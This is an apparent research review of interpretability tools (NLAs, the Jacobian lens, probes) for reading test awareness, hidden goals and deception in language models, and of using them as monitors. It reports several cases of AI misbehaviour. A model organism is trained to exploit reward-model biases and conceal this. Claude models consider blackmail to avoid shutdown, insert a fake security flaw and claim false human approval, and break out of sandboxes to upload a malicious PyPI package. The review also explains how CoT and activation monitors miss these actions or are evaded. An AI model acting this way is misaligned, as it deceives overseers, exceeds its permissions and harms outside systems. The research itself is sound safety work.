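Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) examines the same phenomenon on a larger scale, in a version of the model other than the final one. The researchers again sampled 50 tokens per transcript. Another grader then read the relevant descriptions alongside the nearby text and judged whether the model had only noted that a grader existed or was working out how to satisfy that grader.

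Both kinds of awareness were more common in coding tasks that Anthropic had already classed as easy to exploit, and the second kind occurred almost only in those tasks. Most cases were harmless. Awareness increased during training, and almost none of it appeared in the model's text.

The researchers checked these findings with probes built from pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt stated that the assistant was writing code, and the other added that it was in training and would be graded. The probes scored higher on transcripts that the NLA had flagged. The researchers also tried to measure the same thing with sparse autoencoders but failed, perhaps because no single feature corresponded to such a complex idea.

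A monitor that read the chain of thought (CoT) flagged far fewer transcripts than the NLA. But the CoT monitor looked only for references to instructions that didn't exist, which are an indirect sign of grader awareness, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of evidence. A CoT monitor with better instructions might have found more.

Steering provided the causal evidence. When the researchers suppressed grader awareness, the model was less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. These are mostly habits of presentation, and the model's solutions stayed largely the same. It also earned less reward.

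Grader awareness wasn't the only cause of these habits. When the researchers rewrote training tasks to look more like real use, the habits became less common, but the NLA measure fell only modestly. Even so, this is the strongest case so far of a verbal reading finding something missing from the text, because it covers many transcripts, a separate method supports it, and changing the internal state changed the model's behaviour.

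### Reading a motive in one transcript

The same system card contains readings of individual decisions, which are harder to verify. In one session, a coding agent found a finished solution in the project's history and copied from it, which the task did not forbid. In its CoT, the agent acknowledged the solution and justified using it as sensible engineering. The NLA's reading at that point described "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'".

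If that description is right, the model internally represented its justification as an excuse, which the text alone could not have confirmed. But the chain of thought already contained the decision to copy, so the verbalizer might only have inferred the excuse from it, as a sceptical reader would.

In another session, a simulated user asked the model whether it would consent to retraining. The model calmly declined and wrote that it would not sabotage anything. The NLA described the model as "weighing sabotage to avoid its own dissolution of awareness". Anthropic warns against taking this description as the model's real attitude, because the conversation was about the model's autonomy and the verbalizer may have picked up associations with that subject. A developer who treated every such description as a hidden motive would raise many false alarms.

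A different method can sometimes answer the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. This could have been deception, since the model was instructed to report results accurately.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, confirmed that the model had computed its answer early and that this answer had outweighed the calculator's. The graph supports the account of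 how the model reached 491, but not the claim about its intentions.

### Recovering the steps of a calculation

A verbalizer would be most valuable if it could recover the steps of problems that a model solves without writing down its working.

Researchers tested this with publicly available NLAs for the open models Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the models about 900 school math competition problems and had them answer immediately. They then used the NLAs to describe the activation at the last token before the answer, and graded whether each description contained a plausible method, intermediate values and a coherent route to the answer.

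The table covers the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma and Llama each solved 45. Qwen's descriptions were of little use.

| What the description contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, anywhere | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| A hint of reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
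| Something like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

In one of the best cases, when Gemma had to find the slope of a line, the description contained the right formula, an intermediate value and the final answer. But such cases were rare, and the descriptions were least informative when the model was wrong, which is when an overseer would most want to know what happened.

Even the successes may not reflect the model's reasoning. A verbalizer that can recover the problem and the likely answer could make up a method that connects them. Making one up would be easier when the answer is right, which fits the pattern in the table.

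Further tests made this explanation hard to rule out. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write fake descriptions from the problem statements alone. The second half of the NLA rebuilt the activation about as well from the best of ten fakes as from the real description. The researchers also gave activations from the problem text to an activation oracle for another model, Qwen3 8B. The oracle produced excellent solutions, but it did so just as often when Qwen3 itself had got the answer badly wrong.

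The NLAs also weren't precise enough to track small details. The researchers varied the price in a problem about how many cans of soup one dollar would buy. For all three models, the average activation across these versions was closer to the real activations than the NLA's reconstructions were. Gemma's NLA still picked up some of the differences between prices, while Qwen's apparently picked up none.

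One description seemed to explain a wrong answer from Gemma. It indicated that Gemma was looking for the smallest pseudoprime (a composite number that passes a test for primes), which is the number Gemma gave. But Claude Opus guessed the same mistake without seeing the description. Editing the mistake out of the description and steering Gemma with the vector difference between the original and edited descriptions led it to the correct answer, but a similar vector from an unrelated problem also did so 17% of the time.

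These NLAs can therefore recover some hidden steps, but not reliably. The models were small and got most of the problems wrong, so there may often have been little reasoning to find. Larger models might give better results. In Claude, the J-lens found intermediate steps such as "spider", but those problems needed only one or two simple steps.

### Reading the monitor's activations

Verbal readings could also reveal what a monitor has detected but not reported. A small model reviewing a stronger agent's work might internally represent something as suspicious but still answer "no" when asked whether the agent cheated.

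Researchers tested this with small Qwen and Gemma models as monitors, which read records of other agents' coding work, some of it involving reward hacking, and gave a yes-or-no verdict. An NLA described each monitor's activations in words. A simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, then used the words in these descriptions to judge whether the agent had cheated.

When the researchers took descriptions from eight evenly spaced points in each record, the classifier beat the monitor's own verdict on only one of three datasets. Most of the descriptions were about the text the monitor was reading at that moment. An honest run and a dishonest run of the same task had nearly identical descriptions, both about the format of command-line output.

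The classifier worked much better when it read the activations at the moment the monitor answered the question. It then beat the monitor's verdict on nearly all the data, including records from which the researchers had removed the agent's reasoning. The exception was a set of records that still contained the agent's original reasoning. Asking the question apparently brought together information that was scattered across other positions or absent from them.

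A classifier that read the monitor's own chain of thought still caught more of the cheating the monitor had missed than one that read the NLA descriptions, and a probe on the activations did best overall. Much of what the monitor had left out of its verdict therefore appeared in its written reasoning when it was allowed to produce any.

The CoT and NLA classifiers made only some of the same errors. The CoT classifier corrected more of the NLA classifier's errors than the reverse, but the NLA classifier caught some cases that the CoT classifier missed. Combining them might help, although the researchers didn't show that doing so would catch more cases at the same false-positive rate. The experiment measured how well a monitor understood an agent's behaviour, so it isn't evidence about whether an NLA could reveal the agent's own intentions.

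### Broad impressions and specific reasons

Verbal readings have done best at showing that a model has recognized that it is being tested or that its work is being graded. The evidence is good for comparisons between groups of transcripts, where the readings change with the situation and other methods mostly agree with them. It is much weaker for readings that explain why a model took a single action, and weakest for readings of the individual steps in a calculation.

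This fits researchers' finding that NLA descriptions are right about themes more often than about details. A suspicion of being tested is a theme that can last for a whole conversation, while the effect of a particular hint or number is a detail. In Denamganaï's hint test, the hint never appeared in the NLA descriptions, although a probe could detect its effect. Replacing the descriptions with the logit lens or an activation oracle didn't help much.

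If a misaligned goal steers a model across many tasks, signs of it might appear often enough for random sampling to find them. But an auditor would also need to know what the goal is, and that may depend on the kind of detail that verbal readings often get wrong.

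## Can internal readings expose a misaligned goal?

If "cheat" appears in a reading while the coding agent edits a test, that is evidence about one edit. It becomes evidence of a goal if the same idea recurs in unrelated tasks. An auditor who knew about the goal should also be able to predict what the agent would do in a new situation. Altering the pattern behind the reading should change the agent's choices as we would expect if it had that goal.

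Passing thoughts fail these tests in different ways. "Blackmail" may appear while a model reads about an affair and disappear when it starts working on a spreadsheet. "Assistant" may appear at the start of every reply without explaining any of them. "Spanish" may appear while a model writes Spanish without affecting which language it uses.

### A model that exploits its graders

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model, for research, with the hidden aim of exploiting such errors.

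Researchers invented a paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, which claimed that all reward models share 52 biases. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about this paper, then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. The model also acted on the other five, which it had only read about. This is good evidence that the model had an aim behind its habits, because 47 separate habits would not explain why it acted on the other five biases.

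Four teams investigated the model without knowing about its training. The three that discovered its goal had its weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with it. Anthropic reports that tools for reading a model's internals helped in its earlier audits by leading the auditor back to the training documents that revealed the goal. A developer can't count on finding such documents, because the data behind a real misaligned goal might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

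### The automated audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA) could reveal the aim without those documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about the earlier experiment. The auditor could talk to the flawed model, and they gave it different combinations of an NLA, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a search tool for the training data. It had to name the root cause of the model's odd behaviour and list as many odd behaviours as it could find.

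The researchers trained both the NLA and the SAE on generic text that didn't include the Oxford documents. This made the test harder, because in earlier work an SAE had helped an automated auditor only if its training data included those documents.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report won if it established that the model knew its biases were a documented phenomenon, for instance by naming the Oxford study or by finding readings in which the model labelled its own behaviour as reward-model bias. An earlier version of the grader gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so the researchers added a clause to correct this. They adjusted the grader until it agreed with their own judgements of 22 reports, then left it unchanged. The correction seems reasonable, though it favours the kind of tool they were testing. A win also doesn't establish that the model wanted to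 exploit its biases, only that it knew about them.

| What the auditor had, besides conversation | How well it found the root cause |
|---|---|
| An NLA, no training data | Won 12% to 15% of the time |
| Other internal tools, no training data | Won less than 3% of the time |
| Search of the pretraining data, which included the Oxford documents | Did well, and the NLA added nothing |
| Search of all the training data | Did worse than with the pretraining data alone; the NLA helped, the SAE didn't |

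In a typical success with only an NLA, the auditor asked for something like a recipe, noticed the chocolate in the reply, and used the NLA to read the activations across that reply. Some of the NLA's descriptions called the behaviour an instance of "known reward model biases", most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

The auditor did worse with more data because it expected misalignment to come from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. With only the pretraining data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. When an auditor can search such documents, reading activations may be a distraction.

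Without the documents, the NLA helped considerably, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. Repeating the audit could help. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 26% if each had a 3% chance. Someone would still have to recognise the correct report. The win rate also doesn't measure how often an auditor with an NLA would accuse a harmless model.

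SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the audit. They had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected those biases.

The NLA helped the auditor link a behaviour to its cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found. Conversation alone can reveal a lot of odd behaviour. An earlier Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

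Goals that a model doesn't hide are also easier to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which a person and an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and didn't flag two harmless ones. The case for internal readings is therefore strongest when a model conceals its goal, as in the reward-model audit.

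### Choosing the layer

The NLA in this audit read a layer just before the middle of the network. The researchers chose that layer because earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias there. When they trained NLAs about two-thirds of the way through the network, the descriptions often mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

Anthropic's NLAs usually read a layer two-thirds of the way up the model. An auditor who knew nothing about this model would probably have used that layer and missed the root cause. The win rate of 12% to 15% therefore depends partly on knowledge that a real auditor wouldn't have. Reading several layers would reduce this problem, but would require either more NLAs or one trained on many layers.

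### Starting the reader from the flawed model

The researchers used the flawed model as the starting point for the NLA, as they would when auditing a production model. The verbalizer's weights therefore contained knowledge of the Oxford paper, even though the NLA's training text didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the training drew this knowledge out.

An auditor looking for leads can use ideas from either the activation or the verbalizer's memory, because both can point to a real property of the weights.

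A verbalizer that retains information from the Oxford paper might detect a recipe with chocolate and supply the rest itself. Li and colleagues found this kind of error in their experiments with invented people. The possibility of such an error is a problem for the claim that the model was thinking about reward models when it added the chocolate.

The result from the later layer counts against this explanation. The NLAs for that layer presumably also started from the flawed model, so their verbalizers should have retained as much knowledge of the paper, yet their outputs contained no references to reward models. The NLA's output seems to have depended on what was in the activation.

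A direct control would be to apply the same NLA to an ordinary Haiku 3.5 as it processes the same text. If the descriptions still mentioned reward-model bias, the idea would be coming from the verbalizer. Researchers could also start an NLA from the ordinary model and use it on the flawed one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they haven't studied this carefully. Anthropic has released an open-source replication of the flawed model, so outside researchers could run similar controls.

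Activation oracles avoid this confound when researchers train them only on the original model, as Karvonen and colleagues did. Anthropic reports that these oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks. On the fourth, the task with encoded instructions, prompting the model worked better than reading its activations.

The task closest to finding a misaligned goal used the models that had learned to give bad advice. Anthropic scored the auditor's report out of five and considers two a good score, although a two requires only that the auditor identify the subject of the advice. The oracle did at least as well as a method that combined several internal tools.

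### Standing traces in two flawed models

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) is a useful check on the reward-model audit because it has no verbalizer that could repeat memorized content from the Oxford paper. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports J-lens readings of a model with the same hidden aim and of a baseline without it.

The researchers read the activations at the start of each reply. Some prompts were neutral ("What is 17 times 23?"), some touched on a subject where the model had a bias (a recipe for banana bread), and some asked the model about itself. "Reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 words for all three kinds of prompt, most often when a bias was relevant. Neither word appeared for the baseline on any prompt, or when the logit lens was applied to the flawed model at the same positions.

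These readings recur across unrelated tasks, and the comparison with the baseline shows that they come from the flawed model's training rather than from the prompts. They are weaker evidence of what the model is trying to do, because "reward" and "bias" would fit a model that tries to avoid bias as well as one that exploits biased graders. These words appeared among ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "prompt", so an auditor without a baseline might not have noticed them. The readings also don't establish that these patterns drive the model's choices. Testing that would require changing the patterns and checking whether the chocolate disappears.

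MacDiarmid and colleagues trained the second flawed model on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning in the kind of coding environments Anthropic uses for its production models. The model learned to cheat on many tasks and began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. Safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent.

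Gurnee and colleagues compared four versions of a model: a clean baseline, the model after it had read the documents, the model after reinforcement learning, and the model after safety training. They used 40 ordinary coding prompts, such as a request for a function that validates credit card numbers. They forced each reply to begin with "I" and counted words related to deception in the J-lens reading at that token.

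The baseline's readings contained words such as "code" and "request". Readings from the other three versions contained "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick", although the prompts gave no reason to deceive anyone. Reinforcement learning made these words more common, and safety training reduced them without eliminating them. On prompts unrelated to coding, the readings showed no such signal in any version, which is consistent with the remaining misbehaviour being limited to coding.

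But the words were already common in the version that had been trained on text about cheating but hadn't yet been through reinforcement learning. The readings may therefore reflect what the model had learned about cheating as much as any intention to cheat. The signal was also weaker across the first 20 tokens of the replies the model wrote freely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the J-lens to screen for misalignment introduced in training. That seems about right, since such words would justify a closer look but wouldn't establish what the model is trying to do.

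### Removing the suspicion of a test

Gurnee and colleagues also changed the patterns they had read in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during the blackmail scenario. As the model read the emails about the affair, the readings contained "leverage" and "scandal". When the model reached the plan to shut it down, they contained "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before its turn to respond, they contained "threatening", "murder" and "solution". These words follow the plot closely, so they could come from a model that is considering blackmail or from one that has understood what sort of story it is in.

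"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early. To test whether this suspicion affected the model's behaviour, the researchers picked 28 tokens that clearly indicated an artificial situation, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". They deleted the corresponding directions at every token position in the middle and later layers. They then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the deletion.

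| | Unchanged | With test-related words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote that it suspected a test | 71% | 3% |
| The model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

A difference of 13 cases is very unlikely to be due to chance. The deletion could have weakened something besides the suspicion, but the model's written reasoning supports the researchers' explanation. In runs without the deletion, the model usually began by calling the situation a test of its ethics. With the deletion, it treated the shutdown as real, and in some runs it concluded that blackmail was its only option.

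This is strong evidence that suspecting a test helped restrain the model, but weaker evidence that the model had a misaligned goal. In 93% of the runs with the deletion, the model still didn't attempt blackmail, usually because it considered blackmail wrong regardless of its own situation. The six prompts were versions of one story, so we can't tell from them whether a wish to survive influences the model in other situations. To test for such a goal, researchers could look for "survival" and "preservation" in the model's internal readings during ordinary work and check whether suppressing them changes what the model does.

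An experiment with a harmless aim comes closer to meeting all the conditions for evidence of a goal. Researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles, without training it on the tasks themselves. The model then behaved better in similar tasks even without interruptions. "Ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its readings during those tasks, and deleting them largely reversed the improvement. A lasting disposition can therefore leave words in the activations that an auditor can read and that affect the model's choices, at least if the training expressed that disposition in words.

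The J-lens has also revealed thoughts behind individual acts by production models. In one session from the audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a security flaw in some code and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The J-lens readings included "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at the word "add", before its text contained any hint of deception. In another session, the model had a second agent approve an action and then claimed a person had approved it, and the readings included "fake" and "fraud". These are useful clues about what the model recognised, but each comes from a single session.

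Automated investigators can use such readings too. Gurnee and colleagues gave an investigator 18 claims about Opus 4.6's thinking in six transcripts from the NLA study. With J-lens readings, it did about as well as with NLA descriptions on four transcripts and worse on the other two. In one of those two, Opus answered an English message in Russian. Unlike the NLA, the J-lens returned nothing related to Russian until the message mentioned vodka. The J-lens may similarly miss an assumption or aim that affects a model long before anything related to it appears in the text.

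### Unplanned misbehaviour

In 2026, Anthropic used internal readings to investigate Claude models that had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents in September. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its chain of thought.

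The investigators wanted to know whether the model really believed this, and most of their evidence came from text and behaviour. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received, one at a time, and the copies attributed 79% of them to real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised an output as real in its CoT in only three cases. The investigators also replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload, adding evidence that its target was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it acted outside its permitted environment about as often as before.

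The internal readings gave some further reason to doubt the CoT. The model explicitly called its environment simulated for 234 actions. For 44 of these, the NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real, but nothing in the surrounding text did. Anthropic also used the template lens (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, T-lens readings for words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

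The NLA result is hard to interpret because the environment was real. At one point, the model wrote that it was on a simulated page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA's output described a real one. The verbalizer may have inferred this itself from information about the page, just as the separate copies of Mythos 5 did. The T-lens can't make such inferences, but the difference it found was small. Anthropic describes the results as inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state.

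The readings about motives were weaker still. The investigators asked Mythos 5 whether its actions could harm anyone, and looked at 2,430 answers in which it called them harmless. For 103 of these, the NLA repeatedly produced descriptions of the model as rationalizing, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this description may simply refer to the answer itself, in which the model was arguing that its environment was simulated.

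The investigators asked another model involved in the incidents, an unreleased research model, whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 210 answers, the model said it would stop but then carried on with the task, and the NLA gave a stable sign of rationalization in 10 of them. For comparison, the NLA gave no reliable sign of rationalization in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. But those answers presumably contained no argument for continuing, so the NLA might again have been describing the text.

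None of the methods found a goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, which are tendencies in how the models pursued a task. The best evidence that these tendencies recur came from the models' behaviour. In simulated versions of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5 also often tried to break out of restricted environments in ordinary coding tasks.

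A text monitor could have done better without internal readings. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the chain of thought led it to classify the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the same monitor flagged about 50%. In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 described its target as a real company, so the investigators didn't need an internal reading to tell that it had identified the target as real.

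Anthropic's pre-release testing, which included NLA readings of a version of Mythos 5, gave no sign of misbehaviour this severe. The tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Internal readings are limited in the same way as behavioural tests, because they can reveal only what a model represents in the situations someone thinks to test.

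### Are planted goals easier to read?

The main objection to the evidence from model organisms is that a planted goal may be much easier to read than one that arises in ordinary training. In the reward-model audit, the training documents described the flaw in words, which gave the model a phrase for what it was doing. A goal that develops because training rewarded certain actions may never have had a name. An NLA might describe the actions but not what they have in common, and there might be no single word for the J-lens to show.

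The results partly support this objection. In the model that learned to cheat at coding, words such as "fake" appeared after the model had read about cheating but before it had practised cheating. Models that learn a flaw from synthetic documents have also been easier to audit than those that learn it from demonstrations. In ordinary training, a model might practise a behaviour so often that the behaviour becomes automatic and bypasses the J-space.

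In some respects, though, planted goals are harder to find than goals that arise by accident. Marks and colleagues trained their model to conceal its goal, and an accidental goal might not come with such training. Reinforcement learning also strengthened the deception-related words in the second flawed model, so a tendency learned through rewards can leave readable traces, even if documents supplied the vocabulary. Internal readings have also revealed things that nobody planted, including Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning about a grader and Opus 4.6's intention to fake a security flaw.

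The reply shows that the tools can read more than planted phrases. But the unplanned examples are thoughts about a situation or intentions behind a single act. None of them is a misaligned goal that persisted across unrelated tasks, so the objection still applies to the kind of goal that developers most want to find.

A better test would use a model that acquired its aim from rewards alone. Anthropic has trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage cheating. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI agents' attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the production models tested ever did. Auditors could investigate a model like this without knowing how its training had gone wrong or which layer to read. They could also apply the same tools to an ordinary version to measure how often they indicate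 a hidden goal where none is known to exist.

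## Would internal monitoring keep working in training and deployment?

A monitor in everyday use has to keep up with every agent a developer runs, while an auditor can spend days on one suspicious transcript. The monitor's cost to run therefore matters as much as its accuracy.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) require the most compute of the tools. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. They consider it infeasible to describe every token of a reinforcement learning run, and impractical to do so for even one transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Transcripts in production audits are often longer than that.

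### One session of 100,000 tokens

Suppose a model with 27 billion parameters produces an agent session of 100,000 tokens. Writing a 500-token description of one activation per token would take 50 million tokens. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a describing model of the same size would use about 27 trillion operations per description. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that probes on every layer of a model this size need 377,000 operations per token, or about 38 billion for the whole session. One description therefore takes about as much computation as probing 700 sessions.

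The Jacobian lens (J-lens) needs an intermediate amount of compute. For activations of 8,000 numbers, it takes 64 million multiplications per layer, plus 800 million to score a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A monitor that checks for a fixed list of words can skip nearly all of this by using only those words' directions. Checking for the 28 test-related tokens from the blackmail experiment would take 224,000 multiplications per layer, the same as running 28 probes.

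Better lenses needn't take more compute to run. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, excludes from the average the kinds of activations that produce poor readings. It finds intermediate concepts more reliably than the original lens and is still one linear map per layer.

Preparing the tools can also take a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning stage for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the largest models may require a prohibitive amount of compute. By contrast, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses single neurons as detectors, which requires no training. The neurons generally found harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

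### Deciding where to generate sentences

These differences suggest monitoring in stages, using methods that need little compute to select where to run an NLA. Probes and a short list of lens words would score every token as the agent works. Software would then select the highest-scoring sessions and the 20 most suspicious positions in each. The NLA would describe those positions, and a text monitor would use the descriptions and the transcript to flag sessions for human review.

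If the first stage flagged 1% of a million such sessions, the NLA would write 100 million tokens, only a thousandth of what the sessions contain.

Anthropic ran a staged search of this kind on text to find more cases like the break-ins by its models, as described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four because it overlooked the set of transcripts that contained it.

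The same thing can happen with activations, since later stages only receive what the first one flags. If probes flag 60% of the bad sessions and the later stages detect 90% of those, the system catches 54%. An NLA also can't reveal an unexpected thought at a position that the probes never select.

A developer could therefore reserve some descriptions for fixed positions, such as the start of each reply or the moment before an irreversible command, and some for randomly chosen sessions. The random sample would also help estimate how much the first stage misses, but it would provide little assurance about rare events. If a thorough review of 1,000 unflagged sessions found nothing wrong, the true rate of bad sessions among all unflagged ones could still be 0.3%, or about 3,000 in a million.

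### Rewarding harmless readings

A developer with a working internal monitor could also use it in training, for example by penalising the coding agent whenever "cheat" appears in a reading. As with a penalty on the chain of thought (CoT), the agent might stop tampering with tests, or it might keep tampering but represent it differently, and the developer couldn't tell which from the readings. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) describes experiments in which language models did adapt to monitors that read their activations.

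A penalty would also apply to thoughts that developers want a model to have. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web and received fabricated results about Anthropic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-lens returned "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison" as the model read the results, because the model had recognised an attempt to manipulate it. Penalising "fake" and "fraud" might make a model worse at spotting such attempts.

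The main argument for keeping readings out of the reward is that developers need some evidence that training hasn't pushed the model towards merely looking harmless. As written reasoning becomes less informative, activations are one of the few remaining sources of that evidence. Verbal readings are also wrong often enough that penalizing the model based on them would partly train it on the verbalizer's mistakes.

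Limited use of internal monitors in training may be justified. Korbak and colleagues would accept a slightly less monitorable CoT in exchange for much better alignment, and the same tradeoff could arise with activations. The amount of optimization pressure matters too. Choosing the best of eight finished models by their readings conveys at most three bits of information about what scores well on the monitor, whereas a million scored episodes could convey a million bits. A developer could also train with one tool and keep another for auditing, though this helps only if a model that adapts to the first doesn't also evade the second.

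Developers can use readings to improve training without including them in the reward. NLA descriptions helped Anthropic find the badly translated examples that made Opus 4.6 answer in Russian. In another case, Opus 4.6 kept giving 48 as the answer to a problem although its written working repeatedly came to 24. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that it had memorised a wrong answer, and the NLA helped them trace the behaviour to the training data. Correcting faulty data removes a cause of the problem, whereas penalising a reading may change the reading and leave the problem in place. Many rounds of correction could still favour models that don't alert the monitor, but the pressure is much weaker than from a penalty. It seems better to use readings for diagnosis by default, and to include them in the reward only where a developer has another way to check the result.

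### Training what the model would say

Developers can also change what appears in the J-space without measuring it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes one such method, counterfactual reflection training, which made Claude Haiku 4.5 behave better in tasks it had not been directly trained on.

The researchers had Haiku 4.5 begin 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments and stopped it at a random turn in each. In some cases it had already done something wrong, such as silencing a failing test, while in others it had only had the opportunity to. They then inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

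To produce the answers, they gave the model twenty principles from the constitution that Anthropic has written for Claude, and had it apply the relevant ones to the task in a few paragraphs. They left the principles out of the final training examples, so the model had to learn to bring them up unprompted. Training counted errors only in the reflection:

loss = −Σ log p(rᵢ | task so far, question, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

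Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the tokens of the reflection. The model gets no reward or penalty for anything it did in the task.

The researchers then tested the model without interrupting it. In 27 transcripts, a coding agent had failed to find a bug and planted one itself, and the model had to summarise the agent's progress. In 100 role-plays, the model played a professional with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as by exaggerating legal risks to earn bigger fees. A language model graded the responses from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive). The researchers also repeated the tests after deleting the J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active.

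| | Planted bugs | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original model, words deleted | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training, words deleted | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Deleting the words removed nearly all of the improvement on the planted bugs. On the hidden instructions, deleting them made both models more deceptive, but the trained model's lead fell only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of that improvement must have come from something other than the deleted words.

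The word "honest" in a reading of such a model is weak evidence that the model has become more honest, because the developer has trained it to talk about honesty when interrupted. The word should appear whether or not the model's behaviour has improved. The behaviour did improve here, but the developer had to test it to find out. Training on reflections that excused a bad habit might fill the readings with excuses instead. An auditor could check whether "fake" still appears when the trained model does fabricate something.

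Ordinary chat training affects the J-space too. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the readings from a chat-trained Claude model included "unsafe" and "WARNING" before the message ended. At the same word, the version without chat training gave "pain", "now" and "feels". Readings can therefore change between versions of a model even if no developer rewards them, so alarm thresholds set on one version may be wrong for the next.

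They can also be wrong when the model is put to a new use. When the chat-trained model played a character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared at the start of its replies. A monitor that treated "fictional" as a sign that the model suspected a test would raise false alarms in every app that offers role-play.

### If the reasoning never becomes text

A model that fed vectors back to itself for hundreds of steps could deliberate at length without writing anything. GPT-6 Astra doesn't seem to do this, but a future model might. The way each tool works gives some idea of how well it would monitor such a model.

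Probes would need the least change, because the vectors are activations, which a classifier can take as input. Labels would be harder to get, because most now come from language models that read text, and these would have nothing to read between the question and the answer. Developers would have to base more labels on outcomes, such as whether the agent had altered the test.

The J-lens would probably do worse if a model took many vector steps before each word, since the lens's errors already grow with distance from the output. With 500 such steps, a thought's effect on the next word could depend on everything computed in between, and much of that effect might cancel out in the average. The model might also stop using wordlike representations, since a vector that only the model will read doesn't have to resemble a word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*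 suggests that models may reason in words because words are nearly all they take in and can produce.

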